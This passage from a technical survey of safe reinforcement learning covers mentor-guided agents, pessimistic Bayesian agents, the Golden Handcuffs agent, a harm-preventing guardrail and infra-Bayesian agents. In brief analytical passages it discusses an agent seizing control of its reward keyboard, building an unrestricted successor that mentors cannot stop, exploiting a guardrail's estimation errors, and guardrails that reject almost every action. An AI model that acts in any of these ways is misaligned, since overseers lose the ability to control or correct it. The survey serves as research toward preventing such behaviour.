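Local generalization requires the mentor to leave a margin of safety. Suppose a robot is approaching a ledge, and driving on is fatal once the robot is within half a metre of it. A mentor who always stops at one metre satisfies the assumption with L = 2 per metre. This mentor drives on only from positions more than a metre from the ledge, so an agent that wrongly drives on inside the fatal zone must be copying what the mentor did at a position more than half a metre from its own. A mentor who drives right up to the fatal zone doesn't satisfy the assumption for any L, because two almost identical positions then require different actions and confusing them is fatal.

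The distance need not be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two images far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L or construct the encoding, but it must be able to measure how far a new case is from the nearest earlier one. This amounts to recognizing unfamiliar situations without error, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem.

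Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, a single wrong action could be fatal anywhere, so the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly. The 2024 paper proves that an agent that makes a sublinear number of queries can't do this in general, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### How small risks add up to certain catastrophe

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if its mentor never would. This holds even if the agent knows L and the complete sequence of inputs beforehand.

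In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, and the other carries a small risk that is largest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

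With a million steps, 100 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,900 sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, or about 500,000 times in total. Each wrong guess causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 40,000 on average and at most 1 in 20,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The proof sets the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps. With only 100 sections, the agent could query every one, but with a million, each wrong guess would add so little risk that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have at least a 60% chance of survival.

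### What makes a mentor learnable

The agent fails in this construction because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class is simple in a precise sense. This is again a realizability assumption, but about the mentor's policy instead of the environment.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, it is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor stops the robot within some distance c of the ledge, but doesn't know c. At any single position, the mentor might stop or drive on. But no policy in the class drives on at the nearer of two positions and stops at the farther one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction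 with 10,000 sections, every combination is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are partly random, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed reference distribution. For example, with σ = 0.1 and a uniform reference distribution over a ten-metre track, the robot's next position has at most a 1% chance of falling within any given centimetre.

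If an adversary can choose every input, the agent needs a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. Suppose c is one of 1,024 known distances. The adversary can repeatedly present a position that splits the remaining candidates in half and declare the agent's prediction wrong. After ten mistakes, only one candidate is left, so the Littlestone dimension is 10. If c can be any real number, the halving never ends and the dimension is infinite.

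An agent designed to avoid catastrophe can still cope with such a mentor. The adversary has to choose positions closer and closer to c, and local generalization makes mistakes between such similar positions nearly harmless. For inputs along a line, the 2024 paper gives a separate algorithm that divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and reuses the answer throughout that interval. When it has used an interval often enough, it halves the interval and asks again. For L = 1, inputs between 0 and 1 and a million steps, one setting of this algorithm needs at most about 158,000 queries, and its chance of survival is at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's. This bound has no hidden constants.

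### An agent that votes, then checks

For higher-dimensional inputs, the 2025 paper describes a concrete algorithm for two actions. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that represents the whole class and gives each the same weight. At each step it does the following.

1. It picks an action at random, with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It looks for a similar earlier case in which it asked for help and the mentor took this same action. If there is none within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
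3. Otherwise it takes the action it picked.
4. With a small fixed probability, it also asks the mentor in order to learn, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

The random choice resembles posterior sampling, but the agent assigns weights to policies the mentor might be following rather than to environments. The check in step 2 also prevents the agent from trying something merely because a policy with some weight recommends it.

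In the two-action example, the agent stays in the same state until somebody takes *b*. If the mentor always takes *a*, the agent may pick *b* in step 1, but it has no record of the mentor taking *b*. It therefore asks for help and then takes *a*. It never enters the trap, and it doesn't need to know how probable the fatal hypothesis is.

The total extra risk is at most the number of wrong actions times the risk each one adds. The weights limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the check limits the risk from each. With a smaller ε, each wrong action adds less risk, but more situations count as unfamiliar, so the agent asks for help more often.

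### From survival to reward in three steps

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets can earn nearly as much reward as possible while both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than T. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, using the mentor's reward as the standard. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

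It starts with an ordinary learner that observes the mentor's action after every step. If the mentor's policy is in the class, the number of mistakes this learner makes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, or stays bounded if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

The first reduction needs only occasional feedback. The agent asks for help at random and runs the ordinary learner on only those steps. If it asks in one step out of 32, those steps are a fair sample of the run, so it makes about 32 times as many mistakes in the whole run as in the sample. Because of this factor of 32, the mentor's policy has to be in the class. Without that assumption, typical learners have a regret of order √k over k queries. For a million steps and 32,000 queries, multiplying this regret by 32 gives about 5,600 excess mistakes, too many for the rest of the proof.

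The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations, so that each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the paper's formula sets ε at 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes that each add at most 0.1% to the risk, or about 3% in total. The check adds only about 1,000 queries.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this kind of guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This follows because the guarantee must hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior does not depend on the definition, which can even be chosen after the run. In particular, "catastrophe" can mean failing to reach the states that the mentor would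 have reached, in which case a robot that stays safely parked and does nothing useful causes a catastrophe.

It follows that the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is never lower than the mentor's by more than R, the bound on the total extra risk. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most R per step, or T·R over the run, from being in worse states. Plaut and colleagues call this loss state-based regret. The agent can also lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states it reaches. This action-based regret is at most R in total if local generalization also holds for the reward, so the overall regret is then at most (T + 1)·R. Plaut and colleagues also prove a similar bound without that extra condition. The measures that count an agent in hell as a success leave out state-based regret.

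### The price of many dimensions

When an input consists of n numbers, the bounds on regret and on the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the average loss goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large. The following table ignores those constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Bound on average loss after a million steps | Steps needed for a bound of about 3% |
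|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10³³ |

The percentages in the middle column also apply to the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. With ten dimensions, the mentor may therefore have to decide roughly 500,000 out of a million cases. An X-ray image has far more than ten dimensions unless it is encoded very compactly.

The rate is slow because the examples must cover a high-dimensional space, not because of the traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the agent can recover from every mistake. Examples recorded before the run might improve the rate considerably. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the list of representative policies takes too long to compute.

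A bound of 3% on the average loss also allows much larger losses in some runs. For example, the agent could have a 3% chance of falling into a trap almost immediately and earning nothing afterwards.

The agent also has to know T in advance, since both ε and its rate of random queries depend on it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a standard trick can remove this requirement: the agent plans for a short run, then for one twice as long, and so on. But this trick is meant for losses that later success can outweigh, and it seems to fail when there are traps. With one dimension, an agent that plans for 1,000 steps accepts an extra risk of up to about 18%, again ignoring constants. If it enters a trap during those steps, it can't get out by being more cautious later, so its regret can still grow in proportion to T.

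### Asking to see what would happen

Instead of relying on a mentor to demonstrate actions, the agent in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) proposes a policy and requests a rollout, a trial run that shows what would happen if somebody followed it. For a large class of MDPs with traps, the agent's regret is of order √T, and the rollouts it requests contain about log T steps in total. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 lost rewards and 14 rollout steps after a million steps. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two optimistic algorithms that can't ask for help.

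These rates are much better than those of the agent with a mentor, which may lose about 32,000 rewards and ask about 32,000 questions even in one dimension. But they leave out a quantity γ* that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues object that, because of γ*, both the regret bound and the number of rollouts are proportional to T in the worst case. The regret bound is also proportional to the number of states, so it is useless when there are infinitely many. If a proposed policy might be fatal, carrying out the rollouts requires an accurate simulator or an expendable robot.

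### A guarantee only as good as the mentor

Unlike Kosoy's agent, the agent with a mentor doesn't try to outperform the person it asks. If action *b* is good in the two-action example but an overcautious mentor always takes *a*, the agent does the same. It forgoes 0.4 in every round but has zero regret, because the mentor forgoes the same amount.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the mentor to be safe, but it offers little protection if the mentor isn't. If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 at every step, an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe within 50,000 steps still has regret below 1%. In the 2024 paper, they say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

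The mentor must also be consistent. In both papers, the mentor's policy assigns exactly one action to each state, and the agent sees the whole state. A surgeon who decides differently when tired violates these assumptions, as does a driver who brakes because of a noise that the agent's sensors don't pick up. The agent would then see the mentor act differently in what looks like the same state, and the proof that the agent makes few mistakes would no longer apply.

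## Pessimistic Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent copies its mentor and so can't outperform the mentor. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but only in a finite MDP. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have designed three agents for general environments. All three keep a Bayesian posterior over a countable class of environments, which must contain the true one. They let a mentor choose some of their actions, but in the long run they choose most actions themselves.

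### Mentee asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee alongside their theorem about destroyed agents. Mentee has beliefs about its environment and its mentor's policy. It leaves all exploration to the mentor and otherwise acts Bayes-optimally.

The agent defers at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by watching the mentor for one step, two steps, and so on. It measures this learning in bits, by how far it expects its beliefs to move. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. With the settings Cohen and colleagues used, one step of mentoring expected to yield 2 bits adds 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

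They prove that if the effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting, then with probability 1 Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and the value of its policy eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it.

Deferring becomes rare because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. An agent with a billion equally likely hypotheses needs about 30 bits to identify the true one. If its probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, it would eventually gain infinitely many bits from the mentor. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict the reward from the mentor's policy. It can also predict the results of its own policy, which it observes all the time. Since it follows whichever policy it expects to be best, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

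As with asymptotic optimality, this comparison starts from wherever the agent is, even if it is in a trap.

Mentee's design does not keep it out of traps when it acts for itself. In the two-action example, suppose the mentor always takes *a* and Mentee assigns the good hypothesis probability 0.61. Like any Bayes-optimal agent with that belief, Mentee takes *b* the first time it acts for itself. Watching the mentor avoid *b* makes no difference, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. Kosoy's agent would learn from the same observation, since each of its hypotheses links the advisor's behaviour to the environment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalization could still lead it to destroy itself.

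### Mentee in a grid with traps

In the grid experiment with permanent traps, where the asymptotically optimal agents did badly, Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Mentee had to work out which directions the mentor might take from each of the 100 squares. Each square had 15 possible sets of directions, so there were 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, but the agent could learn about each square separately.

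Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points) and earned more than its mentor. It could have done better still, but its probability of deferring fell slowly. The mentor also sometimes led it away from a dispenser, and it was slow to return.

The experiment favoured a cautious learner. Every agent initially treated four possibilities as equally likely for each square: empty, wall, dispenser or trap. A trap gives a reward of −30 forever, so a 25% chance of one makes an unknown square look very bad to any agent that maximizes expected reward. Mentee therefore had good reason to stay on squares the mentor had shown to be safe. An agent that expected traps to be rare or mild would have had less reason to do so.

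### The pessimist turns optimism upside down

To make the agent's own choices cautious as well, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, changed the way it evaluates plans. Their agent ranks the environments in its class by posterior probability and keeps them, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β that the designer has chosen. It then follows the policy with the highest value in the worst environment it has kept:

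π = argmax_π min_ν V_ν^π(h), where ν ranges over the kept environments.

Cohen and Hutter took the idea from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which also keeps a set of plausible environments but judges actions by the best of them instead of the worst. If an untried action leads to very high reward in one plausible environment and disaster in another, the optimistic agent acts as if the high reward will follow, while the pessimistic agent acts as if the disaster will.

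Suppose the pessimist has β = 0.95 and gives the good hypothesis in the two-action example a probability of 0.61. It needs both hypotheses for their combined probability to exceed 0.95, so it judges *b* by the fatal one, under which *b* is worth 0, and takes *a*. If the good hypothesis had probability 0.96, the agent would keep only that one and take *b*, accepting a 4% chance of ruin. So β determines how improbable a danger must be before the agent ignores it.

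Earlier researchers built agents that consider the worst possible result of every action, however improbable. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent still uses probabilities to decide which environments to consider, so it isn't under Knightian uncertainty.

A pessimist has little reason to explore, so it too needs a mentor. It decides when to ask by a variant of Thompson sampling:

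1. It draws one environment and one mentor policy from its posterior, and computes the value X of that policy in that environment.
2. It computes its own pessimistic value Y, which is what its best plan would earn in the worst kept environment.
3. It draws a random positive number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

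If the mentor would earn 0.8 according to the draw and the agent can count on 0.5, the agent defers with 15% probability. If the difference is only 0.02, the probability is 1%. Unlike an ordinary Thompson sampling agent, the pessimist doesn't act on the environment it draws, so an overly optimistic draw only leads it to ask for help.

The last condition makes the agent defer when every plan it can consider might lead to zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay at least slightly above zero, so the agent eventually has at least one plan for which it no longer expects this.

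Like Mentee, the pessimist eventually does at least about as well as its mentor from its current position, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rates for either. They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

### Why the pessimist respects precedent

The main safety theorem applies to any event that a program can recognize, within given limits on time and memory, from the history and the agent's latest action. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

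Let E be the event that a robot drives off its loading ramp, and let μ be the true environment. The proof uses a second environment, μ_E, which behaves exactly like μ until the robot drives off the ramp and gives a reward of 0 at every step after that.

1. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and watch for E. The hypothesis class contains all environments up to a certain complexity, so it contains μ_E too, with some fraction c_E of the prior probability of μ.
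2. As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation changes this fraction.
3. The probability of μ may fall for a while by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.
4. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore stays in the kept set. The agent then values any plan that starts by driving off the ramp at 0. It prefers any other plan with a positive value, and if there is none, it defers.

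The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment.

The theorem about destroyed agents uses a very similar construction, except that the imaginary environment gives very high rewards instead of very low ones.

This protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor drives off the ramp and the rewards continue, the agent has evidence against μ_E, so it no longer has the same reason to avoid the ramp. The event must also be visible in the history, because a program that reads the robot's observations and actions can't detect an injury they don't reveal.

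Under similar conditions, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. It may still take some permitted actions far more often than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", with a reward of 1, and "tails", with a reward of 1/2. Whatever β is, the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer could eventually tell the two apart. This lets the agent outperform its mentor, but it may also make a habit of something the mentor does rarely and harmlessly, as with Kosoy's driver who cuts corners.

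Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, calls the result on novel events unprecedented. The thesis also describes a pessimistic agent that only imitates. If one can limit the probability of an event when the demonstrator acts, one can also limit it when the imitator acts, even in an environment that never resets.

### How much pessimism is enough?

β must be extremely high under the formula for breaking a precedent. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1%, and μ_E has a prior a thousandth as large. To keep the risk below 1%, the designer needs 1 − β = 10⁻⁷, which makes the agent 99.99999% pessimistic.

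Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the probability of the true environment rises. This could raise w(μ) from 1% to nearly 100% and allow about a hundred times as much slack in β. It would not change c_E, because observations from before the event can't distinguish μ from μ_E. If the prior halves an environment's probability for each additional bit in its program, and recognizing E takes 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰.

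Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform people, who often overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen. This is plausible at 99%, but the theorem can require pessimism much closer to 100%, and many useful patterns are not that certain. In a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it was unclear to him how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

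Cohen and Hutter also hope pessimism would stop an advanced agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. Suppose an operator rates the agent's work by typing a number. One hypothesis is that the reward is whatever number somebody types, and another is that it is the operator's satisfaction. A Bayes-optimal agent might gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimist that keeps both hypotheses expects little reward from taking over the keyboard, because under the second one the operator would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument reassuring but informal, and think reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

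### Golden Handcuffs: fear of losing a good position

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain similar protection without searching for a worst case. Their agent maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows for much worse rewards than it will ever receive. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where the designer chooses L. With L = 1,024, all real rewards fall in about the top thousandth of the range the agent considers possible.

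The agent soon learns that its rewards are already high, so it has little to gain and a great deal to lose. The name refers to employees whose pay is too good to risk.

In the two-action example, suppose the fatal hypothesis is that *b* leads to −L forever instead of 0. If L = 10 and the agent gives that hypothesis a 39% probability, the expected value of *b* is 0.61 − 3.9 = −3.29. If L = 1,024, the agent prefers *a* unless it gives the fatal hypothesis a probability below 0.04%.

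At each time step *t*, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. If a mentor's turn is still in progress, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent computes the highest value it can expect from here. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), whatever the value, the agent instead picks a mentor at random and hands over control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
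4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Step 2 is for safety, and step 3 is for learning. Ebtekar and Cohen call the policy used in step 4 the optimizing policy. They allow any number of mentors, human or artificial.

The mentors' random turns become rarer over time, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a turn at step 1,000,000 lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then acts for about 100 steps on average before the next one. Mentors therefore act about 70% of the time at that point. Their share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

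### Regret of order T^(2/3)

The performance theorem limits how far the agent's value falls below that of its best mentor. For every mentor that the agent picks with at least a fixed probability, the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Ebtekar and Cohen deduce that the number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for every ε above 0. In the long run, the agent therefore does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps.

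This improves on the 2020 pessimistic agent, whose theorem gives no rates and covers only one mentor. The exponent also looks better than the 3/4 in Kosoy's bound, but Kosoy counts all the reward that an agent loses by entering a trap. Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so protection from traps must come from their safety theorem.

For the agent to become useful, the safety trigger in step 2 must not go off too often. The expected number of steps at which it does is at most

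L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

For L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is about 71 million steps, however long the agent runs.

The proof depends on the agent having a limited horizon. An agent with a universal prior may take longer than any computable function to become confident that it will *never* see a negative reward. It becomes confident much sooner that it won't see one in the near future, and discounting gives the near future the most weight.

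### Stopping complexity

Ebtekar and Cohen specify which moments alarm the agent using a measure of novelty called stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one piece at a time, and stops at exactly that moment.

The first time a robot drives onto a ramp is a novel moment by this standard, because a short program can identify it with the rule "stop when the robot is on the ramp". The 48,713th time is much less novel, since the program must also contain the number 48,713. An ordinary moment in a routine has no short description except perhaps its time step, which usually takes many bits to write down if it is large.

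A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits stops at exactly this moment. A stopping program of k bits contributes 2^(−k) to it, so moments that are both simple and novel have a high stopping probability. The stopping probabilities along one history sum to less than 1, so the agent can regard only a limited number of moments as very novel.

### The proof that a mentor always goes first

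The safety theorem uses the universal prior, which gives each environment program a probability that halves with each additional bit of length. For every program that halts, this prior includes environments that behave normally until that program halts and then give a reward of −L at every later step. If the program halts only now, such an environment is consistent with the history so far.

The probability that the agent gives to imminent doom is therefore at least a constant times the stopping probability of the present moment. Call the probability of doom p. If doom comes, the value is −L, and otherwise it is at most 1. The expected value is then at most

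1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or lower when p is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 1,024, a doom probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in a mentor.

The same calculation applies to the moment just after the agent has chosen an action. If an action would complete a novel event, its expected value is −1 or lower. The optimizing policy acts only when it has an action worth more than −1, so it never picks that one. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

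L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

for a constant C that doesn't depend on the event, then the optimizing policy never causes E before a mentor has done so.

This holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 theorem left a small chance of failure. It also doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is, because the doom hypotheses are built on whatever the agent currently predicts, even if the true environment has a low prior probability.

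If L is larger than the theorem requires, the protection also covers repetitions of the event. When L is 1,024 times the minimum, mentors must have caused the event at least 37 times before the optimizing policy can cause it. If an event occurs for the first time, say because a mentor made a mistake, the agent immediately hands control to the mentor, who can then try to limit the damage or shut the agent down.

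### What a large L costs

The required L doubles with every additional bit in the event's description. The bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the theorem gives no information until this term is below T, which takes more than 216(L + 1)⁶ steps.

| K(E) + C, in bits | Smallest L | Steps before this term falls below T |
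|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 4 × 10⁷⁴ |

At a billion steps per second, the second row corresponds to about 8,000 years. Ten bits encode hardly more than one character of text, so they won't describe any catastrophe a designer has in mind. Forty bits encode five characters.

A different schedule would reduce this term, which comes from rewards beyond the end of a mentor's turn. With L = 1,024 and γ = 0.99, making every turn about 700 steps longer would remove the factor (L + 1)². But the bound has another term, 4(L + 2)²T^(2/3) · ln(1/w(μ))/ε², where ε is the smallest probability with which the agent picks a mentor that counts. It reflects errors in predicting what the mentors would achieve, and longer turns would not reduce it. With a single mentor, an environment of 1,000 bits and L = 1,024, this term stays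 above T for about 2.5 × 10²⁸ steps.

These are upper bounds, so the agent might do well much sooner. But the safety theorem implies a minimum delay. "The agent takes an action" is also a very simple event, and it occurs at every step. Under the theorem, the optimizing policy therefore cannot act at all until this event has occurred enough times. If recognizing this event takes 10 bits and L is just large enough to protect against a 40-bit catastrophe, mentors must choose every action for about the first 2.4 million steps. For a 100-bit catastrophe, the delay is about 2 × 10²³ steps, or more than six billion years at a million steps per second.

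So the designer can't have both full protection against complicated events and an agent that soon acts on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen recognize that a larger L makes the agent more conservative, and say that experiments will have to show whether a useful compromise exists.

### What the handcuffs don't hold

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every program and no algorithm can decide in general which programs stop. Restricting the prior to fast programs, as Cohen and Hutter did, makes the agent computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may already approximate this kind of prior well enough to make a practical version possible, but the theorems don't cover approximations.

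The agent also avoids beneficial events that have never happened before. If a cure for a disease would be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor could bring about, the optimizing policy won't bring it about either. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe. The agent can still improve on its mentors by combining familiar actions better, as the pessimist does with its coin.

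The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Building one would be an unprecedented event, so the theorem covers it if a short enough program can recognize it in the history. But a successor could take many forms, and a program that recognizes all of them may be long.

The safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the catastrophe. Unlike human overseers who block dangerous actions, mentors don't have to recognize every danger, but they must always know a safe action. This can be hard because a mentor may take over in a situation it would never have reached by itself. For example, a pilot who flies safely from take-off may not know what to do when an autopilot hands over the plane in a steep dive. Ebtekar and Cohen list this problem, that each mentor inherits the past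 actions of the other policies, as an open question.

### Using the worst plausible theory as a guardrail

A separate program can also apply pessimism by checking each action the agent proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies such a guardrail. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories that predict how likely an action is to cause harm, and rejects an action if a plausible theory gives too high a probability.

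A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Let P be the prior probability of the true theory, which must be above zero. If α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm from any action never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories, even if each observation depends on the earlier ones. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, it is enough to use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. They don't say how many observations this takes.

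The guardrail was tested on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories, and each episode lasted up to 25 steps. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005.

Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of an action with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the estimates of all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

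The permitted risk per action must also be low. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with a 10% risk. Taking such an action 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems, and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates, since any practical version would have to approximate the posterior with machine learning.

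## Infra-Bayesian agents: guarantees when the true environment is not in the class

Almost every guarantee so far has assumed realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, replaces realizability with a weaker assumption. Each hypothesis describes only part of how the environment behaves, and the agent plans for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

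### Why the class probably leaves out the truth

Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. Describing the world exactly as an MDP would take an astronomical number of states. A class that included the exact laws of physics would be too large to use, because the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it.

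The true environment can also fall outside the class when it contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may itself lie outside it, and if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is known as the grain of truth problem, and it remains open. Enlarging the class isn't enough. For example, AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside its class.

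### A posterior can be sure of a false model

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or pull a slot machine that pays 1 or nothing. The agent believes the machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time and considers both equally likely. In fact, the machine pays out 55% of the time. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 100 pulls with 55 payouts, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the agent is almost certain of the wrong rate.

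If the rate were 80%, the chance of 55 or fewer payouts would be below one in ten million. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses, and the 20% hypothesis fits the data even worse.

A posterior-sampling agent now draws the 80% hypothesis nearly every time and loses 0.05 per pull forever, so its regret is linear even though no mistake here is irreversible. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent can fail the same way. With z = 0.001, it discards the 20% hypothesis as soon as payouts outnumber failures by five, which leaves it with only the 80% one.

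UCRL2 would work on this machine because its confidence set covers every possible payment rate. But the set contains only MDPs with the states the designer listed. If the payments depend on wear that no state records, the set excludes the true environment and the first step of UCRL2's proof fails. PSRL's proof fails too, because the posterior sampling lemma requires the true environment to be drawn from the prior.

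One response, called agnostic learning, is to assume nothing about the environment and try only to match the best policy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in bandit problems the regret then grows with the square root of the number of policies, so a list of a million policies multiplies it by a thousand. Reinforcement learning is harder still. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

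### Hypotheses that leave something open

Appel and Kosoy introduced their alternative in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted on an internet forum under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. Its basic object is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It values each action by the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the highest value.

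*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains the rule with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would pay less for a bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red can explain this, because if red is less likely than 50%, black must be more likely. A credal set can explain it, because if the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, a $100 bet on either colour has a worst-case value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

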